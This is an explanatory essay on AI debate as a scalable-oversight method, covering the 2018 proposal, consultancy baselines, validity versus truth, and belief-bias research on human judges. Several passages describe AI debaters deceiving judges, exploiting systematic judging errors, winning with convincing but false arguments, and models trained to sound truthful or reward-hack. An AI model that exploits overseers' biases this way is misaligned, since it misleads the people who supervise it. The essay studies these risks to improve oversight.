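# Can human judges in AI debate separate valid reasoning from false premises?

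## What a judge in an AI debate has to decide

AI debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge, usually a person, knows less about the subject than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is a form of scalable oversight, a set of methods by which people, or weaker models they trust, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check themselves.

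Such methods are needed because of how developers train AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that people rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad, and often they cannot. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes a similar point about autonomous AI agents, whose full output even an expert would struggle to assess directly. Other questions require more knowledge or computation than one person has. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives the example of whether an injury amounts to malpractice, which may depend on both medicine and law.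 A right answer may well exist in these cases, but the rater cannot supply it unaided.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, approval does not indicate correctness. Training a model to win approval then concentrates its remaining errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

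### The 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues began with tasks of increasing difficulty. Some tasks people can demonstrate, and a model can imitate them. Others they cannot perform but can still judge, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Harder still are answers with a flaw too subtle for the judge to find. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but that criticism may itself be mistaken, and somebody then has to point that out too. Debate continues this exchange until the dispute comes down to something the judge can settle. The simplest version runs as follows:

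1. Two debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its probability of winning.

In the original version of AI debate, the judge's instruction can be as brief as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so neither has to lie. In most experiments, researchers instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, which lets them measure how often the honest debater wins.

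The paper gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate stops when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge feeling ready to decide is not enough to stop it, because a judge who felt ready after the opening answers would have forgotten about the passport.

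The debaters follow a single line of argument through a much larger tree of possible ones, rather than listing every consideration for and against the two places. If both are strong debaters, the result on that line is evidence about the whole tree. For the same reason, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments to win. Irving and colleagues expected some judges to find this rule unnatural. A judge who has seen one argument refuted may still be swayed by another, more emotionally convincing one.

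The verdict also serves as a training signal. The same model can argue both sides and learn from which side wins, as Go programs learn by playing against themselves. After training, the developers can skip the debate and use the opening answer. People cannot judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another model to predict human verdicts.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a weaker language model as the judge throughout *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One player solved a mathematics problem and a second criticised the solution. The researchers sampled the judge's vote eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A mistaken verdict in such a system does more harm than a single wrong answer because it rewards the kind of argument that produced the mistake.

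### The assumption about lying

The proposal rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies gives the opponent an easy way to win, so training should eliminate lying. Irving and colleagues hoped that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy), both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

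They supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Replace the person with a fast algorithm *H* that accepts or rejects what it reads. With a single adviser, the judge can handle questions *q* for which some statement *x* makes *H(q, x)* accept: in effect, questions whose answers are easy to check once somebody has supplied a proof. An opponent changes the condition to

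∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

that is, there is a statement *x* that *H* accepts whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Each further exchange adds another pair of "there is" and "for all". If the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe this class to be far larger than the one a single adviser can reach.

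Counting primes is an example of how debate can reduce what the judge has to check. Suppose one debater states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false. The opponent picks a half with a false count, the first debater splits it again, and after about thirty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition along the way and then check whether that number is prime.

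The algorithm in this argument has limited power but never makes mistakes, whereas people do. Irving and colleagues said that whether human judges are good enough is an empirical question. They worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's validity by whether its conclusion is believable. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes debate as an amplifier that would extend what judges can assess if their ability is above some threshold. Otherwise it would magnify their weaknesses, and debaters would learn to win with convincing but wrong arguments. The threshold is an intuition rather than a result, but it explains why debate's usefulness depends so much on the judges' ability.

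### Consultancy, the comparison

To find out whether a second debater helps the judge, researchers need to compare debate with a procedure that lacks one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for one of two answers and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong one. The judge asks questions and then decides whether to believe the consultant, without an opposing debater who has a reason to expose the consultant's mistakes. Michael and colleagues doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges would see as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate.

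Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In both, one non-expert deals with one expert system that may be unreliable. If the person cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains the system to sound truthful. Consultancy makes this danger explicit, because the adviser is told to mislead in half of the sessions. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy.

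However, the random assignment makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls it a likely weak baseline because an ordinary assistant may be right far more than half the time. The study added a version in which the consultant chooses its answer and a condition in which the judge answers without help. The original comparison is still in use. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) included it in experiments with 507 human judges.

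### Validity, truth and soundness

The judge receives arguments, whether from one adviser or two. An argument supports a conclusion with premises, which are statements it relies on but does not itself prove. It can go wrong in two different ways: a premise can be false, or the conclusion can fail to follow from the premises.

A premise is true or false depending on how things are, and logic cannot settle which. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion is true.

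| Premises | Step to the conclusion | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Valid | Every platypus is a mammal; every mammal has a backbone; so every platypus has a backbone. | True |
| At least one false | Valid | No mammal lays eggs; every platypus is a mammal; so no platypus lays eggs. | False |
| True | Invalid | Some mammals lay eggs; every platypus is a mammal; so some platypuses lay eggs. | True |
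| At least one false | Invalid | Some fish have fur; every platypus is a fish; so some platypuses have fur. | True |

Only the first of these arguments is sound. The second, from the philosophy course notes *Evaluating Arguments*, is valid but has a false premise and a false conclusion. The same notes give a valid argument with false premises that happens to have a true conclusion: fish are mammals, whales are fish, so whales are mammals. The third argument is invalid, even though its premises and conclusion are all true. Replacing platypuses with whales shows why, since some mammals lay eggs and every whale is a mammal, but no whale lays eggs.

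Replacing the words this way works because validity generally depends on an argument's form, not its subject, so a judge can sometimes check a step without understanding what it is about. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Suppose both debaters accept that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who doesn't know these terms can still see that the free functor must be unique.

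Most arguments outside mathematics are not strictly deductive, and their premises may make a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) reports growing support for the view that everyday reasoning largely does not follow deductive rules. A strictly deductive example is still the best place to start because it keeps the judge's tasks separate.

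### Did Mara lie?

In an invented example, both debaters have read a story that the judge has not. On Tuesday several relatives, including Mara, each tell Mara's brother that they have heard nothing about a sale of the family house. The judge has to decide whether Mara lied to him. One debater argues, "Anyone who knew of the sale before Tuesday lied; Mara knew before Tuesday; so Mara lied." But in the story Mara learns of the sale on Wednesday, so she told the truth. The argument is valid but unsound, because its second premise is false.

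This set-up, an information asymmetry, follows the experiments of Michael and colleagues, whose debaters had read short stories averaging about 28,000 characters. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were word for word. The judge needs some such guarantee because, as Irving and colleagues observe, two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever shows the coin.

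The opposing debater might answer "that premise is false". The judge cannot check this by reasoning alone and needs evidence from the story, such as a quotation in which a letter about the sale reaches Mara on Wednesday. Even then, the letter might confirm something Mara had already heard. But if the story contained a telephone call on Monday telling her about the sale, the first debater would have every reason to quote it, so failing to do so is some evidence that she learned of it from the letter. In a consultancy, there is no opposing debater to raise the letter, and a consultant defending the claim that Mara lied would be unlikely to mention it. The judge would have to think to ask when and how Mara found out.

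The opposing debater might instead answer "that does not follow". The judge can check this reply without consulting the story. The test, which Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* gives, is to assume that all the premises are true and ask whether the conclusion could still be false. If everyone who knew before Tuesday lied, and Mara knew before Tuesday, then Mara must have lied. The reply is therefore wrong, even though the debater making it is defending the right answer.

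The reply would be correct if the first debater had made a slightly different argument: "Anyone who lied knew of the sale before Tuesday; Mara knew before Tuesday; so Mara lied." Both premises could be true even if Mara had told her brother everything, so the conclusion would not follow. The judge could see this without any quotations.

Neither kind of assessment settles whether Mara lied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* notes that finding a flaw in an argument does not justify rejecting its conclusion. Suppose the judge is 95% sure of the first premise and 60% sure of the second. Because the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, and the chance of that is at most 5% plus 40%, or 45%. The judge should therefore be at least 55% sure that Mara lied. If the letter then cuts confidence in the second premise to 5%,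 the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, so the argument no longer supports either answer. Mara could still have lied in some other way, and the judge has to weigh whatever else the debaters have presented.

The judge has to decide whether the premises are true, whether the conclusion follows, and which answer is right. The procedure usually records only the last decision. In the training experiments at Google DeepMind, for example, the judge rules on whether the solver's final answer is correct, not on the reasoning behind it. Someone who reads the verdict "Mara did not lie" cannot tell whether the judge believed the letter, accepted the false objection that the conclusion did not follow, or thought that Mara did not seem like someone who would lie.

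## Four confusions and what each does to a verdict

A judge can confuse truth with validity in at least four ways, and they do not all help the same debater. In the story, Mara told her brother on Tuesday that she had heard nothing about the sale, and she did not learn of it until Wednesday, so the honest debater is the one defending her.

One mistake is to think that a conclusion is true because it follows from the premises. The accuser repeats the valid argument that anyone who knew of the sale before Tuesday lied, that Mara knew, and that she therefore lied. The judge sees that the conclusion follows and rules against Mara without asking for evidence that she knew. This mistake favours a debater whose premises the judge cannot check. An honest debater may also rely on such premises, but a request for evidence does them little harm, whereas it may make a dishonest debater lose.

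The reverse mistake is to think a conclusion follows because it is true. Mara's defender might argue, "Anyone who knew before Tuesday lied; Mara did not know before Tuesday; so Mara did not lie." The premises and conclusion are all true in the story, but the argument is invalid. It has the same form as "Anyone who drowned is dead; Julius Caesar did not drown; so Julius Caesar is not dead." A judge who already believes Mara may not notice. To be valid, the argument needs the further premise that anyone who lied knew before Tuesday, which the accuser might have wanted to dispute. This error favours whichever debater defends what the judge already believes. In this case it favours the honest debater, but only because the judge's belief happens to be true.

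Belief can also make a judge reject a valid step. A judge who cannot believe that Mara would lie may wrongly say that the accuser's conclusion does not follow. In the original story the verdict is still correct. But if a cousin had phoned Mara about the sale on Monday, the accuser's argument would be sound, and the judge would reject it for the same reason. This error again favours the debater on the side of the judge's prior belief. It may also mislead the honest debater, who hears that the logic is faulty and explains it again instead of quoting the call.

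Finally, a judge may decide that a conclusion is false because an argument for it has failed. Suppose Mara heard about the sale on Tuesday morning and lied to her brother about it that afternoon, but the accuser carelessly claims that she knew before Tuesday. The defender quotes a diary entry that disproves this, and the judge clears Mara. This error favours a debater who finds a mistake, however minor, in the other side's case. It also favours a debater who makes few claims, because there is less to attack.

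### What a valid argument adds

Treating validity as truth is dangerous because anyone can build a valid argument for any conclusion. To argue for *C*, a debater can pick any statement *Q* and assert "*Q*" and "if *Q*, then *C*". The defender could say that anyone who keeps a diary is honest and that Mara keeps a diary, so she is honest. This argument is as valid as the accusation. Both debaters can always produce a valid argument, so an argument's validity is no evidence about Mara.

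The debaters then compete over whose premises the judge will accept, and AI debaters may be very good at winning. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with a range of human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive than even the experts.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, starts from a question that every debate judge faces: what should someone think of a conclusion after recognising that the argument is valid, but without being sure of its premises? Probability gives an answer. Let *P* be a premise from which *C* follows. *C* is true whenever *P* is true, and it may also be true when *P* is false, so

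Pr(C) = Pr(P) + (1 − Pr(P)) × Pr(C | not P).

The last term is the probability of *C* if *P* is false. Suppose both debaters accept that anyone who knew before Tuesday lied. The judge thinks there is a 0.3 chance that Mara knew before Tuesday. If she did not, the judge thinks there is still a 0.4 chance that she lied, because she could have heard on Tuesday morning. The probability that she lied is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.58. If a quotation then proves that she did not know before Tuesday, the probability falls to 0.4. A judge who confuses validity with truth would have put the probability at 1 before seeing the quotation, and a judge who assumes that a failed argument has a false conclusion would put it at 0 afterwards.

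This calculation assumes that the 0.4 stays the same when the premise is disproved. In a debate between strong opponents, it may need to be lower. If the story contained a scene in which Mara heard the news on Tuesday morning, a capable accuser would probably have used that scene instead of a premise that a quotation could disprove. The failure of a strong debater's chosen argument is therefore some evidence against the conclusion, and much stronger evidence than the failure of a weak debater's argument.

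The formula also limits what a judge can consistently believe about the premise. Since *C* is true whenever *P* is, *P* cannot be more probable than *C*. A judge who is 95% sure that Mara did not lie cannot give the premise that she knew before Tuesday more than a 5% chance. The judge can therefore reasonably say "I don't believe the conclusion, so I doubt the premise", but not "I don't believe the conclusion, so it does not follow". Logic does not determine which belief the judge should change. The judge might instead become more confident in the premise, for instance after reading about the telephone call, and would then have to consider it more likely that Mara lied.

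### Doubt across several premises

Most arguments need more than one premise, and small doubts add up. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how they do so, using "uncertainty" to mean the probability that a statement is false. If a conclusion *C* follows from premises *P*₁ to *P*ₙ, then

U(C) ≤ U(P₁) + U(P₂) + … + U(Pₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Suppes with first proving this rule in 1966. The rule gave the 55% minimum for Mara's guilt in the earlier example. With ten premises, each 95% likely to be true, the uncertainties add up to 50%, so the judge can be sure only that the conclusion is at least 50% likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they all depend on one witness's word and are either all true or all false, that chance is 95%. The conclusion could be more likely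 than any of these figures, since it might be true for some other reason.

A judge who asks only whether each premise is believable would accept an argument with ten believable premises. This favours a debater who builds a long chain of plausible claims. Adams and Levine illustrate the effect with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. Yet accepting all thousand claims of the form "this ticket will lose" means accepting that every ticket will lose, which is false. A judge faces a similar difficulty with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain an error that no participant can locate.

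To do better than the guaranteed minimum, the judge has to know how the doubts are related. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may fail on hard-to-supervise tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

Adding up every doubt can also be too harsh. Suppose the accuser offers two reasons to think that Mara knew before Tuesday: a telephone call on Monday and a conversation on Sunday. The judge is 80% sure of each, and 95% sure that anyone who knew lied. The doubts add up to 5% + 20% + 20%, or 45%. But because the argument needs only one of the two reasons, a refined version of the bound, also in the encyclopedia entry, gives each of them half weight. The total falls to 25%, so Mara is at least 75% likely to be guilty.

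Now suppose the defender proves that the Sunday conversation never happened. If this leaves the judge's confidence in the telephone call unchanged, the doubts add up to 25% (5% + 20%), so the conclusion is still at least 75% likely. Yet the rule from Irving and colleagues that one exposed flaw is enough to win would favour the side that is probably wrong. They recognised this difficulty with arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence, and suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it.

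### The case for using prior beliefs

A debate judge has to decide whether Mara lied, not whether an argument about her is valid, so it would be odd for the judge to ignore everything they know about how people behave. This is a serious objection to treating every influence of prior belief as a bias.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, use Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising beliefs in the light of evidence, to explain why arguments of the same form can differ in strength depending on their content. Their examples are textbook fallacies such as the argument from ignorance, which concludes that something is false because nobody has shown it to be true. *Rational argument, rational inference* gives a broader reason for this approach, which is that logic is of little use in assessing most everyday arguments.

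An argument from ignorance in Mara's defence might be that nobody has quoted a telephone call on Monday, so there wasn't one. Suppose the judge thinks a call is as likely as not, and that an accuser would quote it nine times out of ten if it existed. The accuser's silence then lowers the probability of a call to about 9%. Silence from a consultant defending Mara would leave it at 50%, because the consultant wouldn't quote the call even if it existed.

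Bayesian reasoning also explains how two careful judges can disagree after the same debate. Suppose the quotations are four times as likely to appear in a story where Mara lied as in one where she did not. A judge who began with a 10% belief that she lied should end at about 31% and clear her, while a judge who began at 50% should end at 80% and find against her. Neither has reasoned badly, but if one in ten people in Mara's position lies, the first judge has the better starting point. That rate may be hard to know, because stories in which somebody asks whether a character lied are not a random sample of family life.

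In the usual laboratory test of belief bias, researchers tell participants to assume the premises are true and judge only whether the conclusion follows, so using prior beliefs is an error. In a debate, a judge's prior beliefs may help or harm the verdict, depending on whether they are correct.

Still, a judge should count a prior belief only once. The judge who starts at 10% has already allowed for how unlikely it seems that Mara lied. If the judge then dismisses a valid step because its conclusion is unlikely, they count the same belief again, and evidence that should have raised the probability to 31% might leave it at 10%. A Bayesian defence of prior beliefs does not justify this second use.

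A good prior also doesn't show that the debate is useful. A judge whose first impression is right on 80 of 100 questions can get those 80 right by ignoring the debaters. Debate can improve the result only on the other 20, where relying on prior belief works against the honest side.

### An ideal judge with too little time

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a judge who starts with the right probabilities and updates them perfectly. In its model, called feature debate, a world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The true answer to a question is a number calculated from some of these features. Both debaters know the whole list. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing features, up to *N* each. The judge estimates the answer from what they reveal. A debater scores better the closer its own answer is to the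 estimate and the further away its opponent's is.

The model leaves out lies about features. Kovařík and Carey reason that an opponent could point out such a lie, and the judge could then check that feature and punish the liar. The ideal judge also makes none of the four mistakes about Mara, and any failure comes from a lack of time.

If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the true answer wins, because either debater alone can reveal them all. With one more relevant feature, the true answer is no longer guaranteed to win. In the worst case, the winning answer can be as far from the truth as the scale allows. For some questions, the average error is half the scale.

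Kovařík and Carey constructed questions that produce such failures. To illustrate with Mara's case, suppose five relatives could have told her about the sale before Tuesday. The defender has to show that none did, but has only four turns. The accuser can talk about something else and leave the fifth relative unexamined. The question is unfair because the defender needs a longer argument than the accuser does.

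A different debate might be unstable, with each new fact reversing the answer. The judge might learn first that the letter reached Mara on Wednesday, then that a cousin had telephoned on Monday, and then that the cousin was talking about another house. A judge who thinks further surprises are unlikely will be confident after every statement and may end up agreeing with whoever spoke last.

Debaters can also waste each other's time. The accuser might point out that the postmark on Mara's letter is a year too early, which makes the letter look irrelevant. The defender must then use a turn to show that the post office used the wrong stamp. A more elaborate distraction could take several turns to answer.

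These failures suggest a test that does not require knowing the right answers. Kovařík and Carey show that when the debaters' best answers differ, the one who argues second has an advantage equal to the difference. If changing the speaking order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. Irving and colleagues proposed a related check, which is to ask for the judge's opinion after different statements. If that opinion still swings near the end, the debate has not settled the question.

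The model is more encouraging when each feature provides independent evidence. The judge can then multiply the odds by the strength of each piece, and the order no longer matters. Both debaters do best by using their strongest evidence. If they present it first, the judge can stop once the losing side could not catch up even if all its remaining arguments were as strong as its last.

Kovařík and Carey left the study of judges with wrong priors for future work, but they warned that with such judges, the failures they had found in worst-case worlds might become normal. In their model, once the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, the answer is fixed and the prior has no effect, provided the judge did not rule out the truth from the start. If the debaters run out of turns first, the judge fills the gaps with prior beliefs, so a wrong prior could affect the verdict.

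### Errors that more judges cannot fix

Some judging errors are random, as when one judge misses a date and another misreads a quotation. Adding judges helps with these. If each judge independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of eleven will be right about 92% of the time. But if a shared belief reduces each judge's chance to 40% on a particular question, the majority will be right only about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Irving and colleagues listed majority voting among their possible remedies for belief bias, but it cannot correct a bias that leads most judges to the same wrong answer.

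In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that human evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors of this kind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) is particularly concerned with disputed factual claims, where judges often have strong prior beliefs and AI systems could mislead them with selective evidence. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

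Training can make judges' systematic errors more common in debates than elsewhere. A debater cannot exploit one judge's random slip, because it cannot predict it. But if judges regularly read "anyone who knew lied" as "anyone who lied knew", a debater rewarded for winning may learn to use arguments that depend on this misreading, even if nobody intended to train it to deceive.

Irving and colleagues saw a simple version of this in their 2018 experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random. When two AI debaters chose the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The network's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered around 8 and 9. A 5 was especially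 easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest one could not point to an empty space where an 8 would have had a line.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a way to make debate tolerate some systematic errors. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. One debater defends a statement and the other attacks it. The attacker may overrule the human answers to up to that fraction of the questions. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, the defender can win only with an argument that still holds after those answers are overruled, so an argument that relied on a few mistaken human judgements would fail.

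It is hard to decide which questions to count when measuring how often people are right. People might be right on 99% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters might mostly ask them questions from the other 1%. Developers can see which questions debaters ask, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could establish the error rate when the right answers are often unknown. Irving replied that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers. He also suggested increasing ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then reducing it slightly. He acknowledged that this would set ε by what keeps the system competitive, not by what is safe.

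## Testing whether people separate validity from belief

Wei Dai asked how to find people's error rate when the right answers are unknown. This is easy to answer for validity, because logic determines which conclusions follow from which premises. Psychologists can therefore give people arguments, mark their answers and look for patterns in the mistakes. They have looked for belief bias this way since the 1920s.

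In the standard test, half of the arguments are valid and half are invalid, and each half includes both believable and unbelievable conclusions. Participants must assume the premises are true, so a perfect reasoner would accept all the valid arguments and reject all the invalid ones, however believable their conclusions. Researchers have since given the same test to language models.

### The cigarette syllogisms

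Most modern studies follow the design of *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Its arguments were syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion relating three categories. The table gives one example of each kind of argument and the percentage of participants in the first experiment who accepted that kind as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
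|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive. (46%) |
| Invalid | No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; so some addictive things are not cigarettes. (92%) | No cigarettes are inexpensive; some addictive things are inexpensive; so some cigarettes are not addictive. (8%) |

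The two arguments in each column have the same conclusion but different premises. The lower left argument is invalid because its conclusion can be false when both premises are true. This would happen in a world where some cigarettes are cheap and expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things, since every addictive thing would then be a cigarette.

Twenty-four students each judged one argument of each kind, on four different topics, so the percentages cover more than the cigarette arguments. The premises appeared in short passages written like newspaper articles. Evans and colleagues used only premises that mean the same when reversed. For example, "no cigarettes are inexpensive" means the same as "no inexpensive things are cigarettes". Errors therefore could not come from reading "all A are B" as "all B are A", which critics had blamed for earlier results.

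Three effects follow from the percentages:

- Participants accepted 69% of the valid arguments (the average of 92% and 46%) and 50% of the invalid ones (the average of 92% and 8%). The logic effect is the difference, 19 percentage points.
- They accepted 92% of the arguments with believable conclusions and 27% of those with unbelievable ones, so the belief effect is 65 points.
- With believable conclusions, the gap between valid and invalid arguments was 92 − 92 = 0 points. With unbelievable conclusions it was 46 − 8 = 38 points. The interaction is the difference between these gaps, 0 − 38 = −38 points.

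At face value, the interaction means that people reason about validity only when they dislike the conclusion. For about thirty years, psychologists treated the interaction as the main fact that a theory of belief bias had to explain.

Evans and colleagues ran two more experiments to rule out simpler explanations. In the second, with 64 students, some participants saw only the premises instead of a passage, and some did not have to explain their answers. Neither change made a significant difference. In the third, 32 students were told more emphatically to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. They still accepted 67% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to fully explain their errors.

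### How a shifted threshold can look like worse reasoning

A person more inclined to say "valid" will accept more valid arguments and more invalid ones. Signal detection theory separates this inclination from the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. In this theory, each argument gives the person an impression of its strength. These impressions follow overlapping bell curves for valid and invalid arguments, with valid arguments seeming stronger on average. The person says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds some threshold.

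Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Response bias is the person's general leaning towards one answer, and depends on where they put the threshold. Researchers calculate d′ from the hit rate, the share of valid arguments the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate, the share of invalid arguments they accept.

Put the average of the invalid arguments at 0, the average of the valid ones at d′ and the threshold at *t*. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(69%) is about 0.5, *z*(93%) is about 1.5 and *z*(31%) is about −0.5. Then *z*(hits) = d′ − *t* and *z*(false alarms) = −*t*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

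d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms).

A person could be equally good at detecting validity whatever the conclusion, with a d′ of 1, but set a lower threshold for calling an argument valid when they believe its conclusion.

| Conclusion | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Gap in points | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | −0.5 | 93% | 69% | 24 | 1 |
| Unbelievable | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 | 1 |

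The gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate is 14 points smaller for believable conclusions, although this person's reasoning has not changed. The hit rate was already near its maximum, so lowering the threshold raised it less than it raised the false-alarm rate. A researcher who subtracts one rate from the other would report an interaction and wrongly conclude that belief had made the person reason worse. Testing more people would only make the researcher more confident in this mistake.

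For the cigarette experiment, the formula gives a d′ of 0 for believable conclusions and about 1.3 for unbelievable ones. A changed threshold alone cannot produce that difference, which suggests that belief affected reasoning, but the estimates are imprecise because the table contains only 24 answers of each kind. Two people accepted the invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. If only one had accepted it, d′ for unbelievable conclusions would have been 1.6, and if three had, it would have been about 1.0. Treating all 96 answers as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in d′ runs from just below zero to about 2.6.

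Pooling answers from people with different thresholds for accepting arguments can also understate how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the example of two people who both have a d′ of 1. The stricter one accepts 31% of valid arguments and 7% of invalid ones, while the more lenient one accepts 84% and 50%. Their averages are about 57% and 28%, which give a d′ of 0.76, lower than either person's. If people's thresholds vary more for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling will make them look worse at reasoning about believable conclusions, however large the sample.

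The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. One hit rate and one false-alarm rate per condition are not enough to check that assumption.

### Does belief change sensitivity?

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) collected data that allowed such a check by asking participants how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers shows what a person with a strict threshold would accept, and including less confident ones shows the effect of relaxing it. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC.

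Subtracting percentages makes sense only if the points on this graph lie on a straight line, so that relaxing the threshold raises both rates equally, but signal detection theory predicts a curve. Hayes, Heit and Rotello (2014) recount in *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* that the analysis of the curves gave no evidence that people detected validity better when the conclusion was unbelievable. People were mainly more willing to accept arguments whose conclusions they believed. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is a response bias, and that the usual interaction came from measuring belief bias the wrong way.

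*Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* (Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014) describes the dispute that followed. Klauer and Kellen defended a rival model, in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid or guesses. Their revised version could produce curved graphs and fitted the data better. In that version, belief affected both sensitivity and response bias. Dube and colleagues then used simulations to argue that the revised model fitted better only because it was more flexible than the signal detection model.

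The 2018 meta-analysis by Trippas, Kellen and colleagues had far more data, covering the individual answers of 993 people in 22 studies that all used a six-point confidence scale. The researchers estimated how participants, argument forms and studies differed instead of pooling the answers. Sensitivity was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, on a measure related to d′ that lets the two curves have different widths. The 95% intervals, 0.46 to 0.78 and 0.52 to 0.83, mostly overlapped. The Bayes factor in favour of practically no difference was 7.34, meaning that the data raised the odds of this hypothesis over the alternative about sevenfold.

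The curves were also about equally wide, so the simple formula for d′ is adequate for most such experiments. Older studies without confidence ratings are therefore still usable, provided that the new analysis allows for differences between people and between arguments. When the researchers instead pooled the answers within each study, as earlier work had done, the widths for unbelievable conclusions appeared to differ.

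Belief had a large effect on what people accepted, even though it was irrelevant to the question they were asked. The meta-analysis placed impressions of argument strength on a scale where 0 marks the edge of the most confident "invalid" answer and 1 the edge of the most confident "valid" one. Valid arguments averaged 1.05 with believable conclusions and 0.79 with unbelievable ones. Invalid arguments averaged 0.62 and 0.32, respectively. A believable conclusion raised the average by 0.26 to 0.30 and validity raised it by 0.43 to 0.47, so belief had roughly 60% as much influence as logic.

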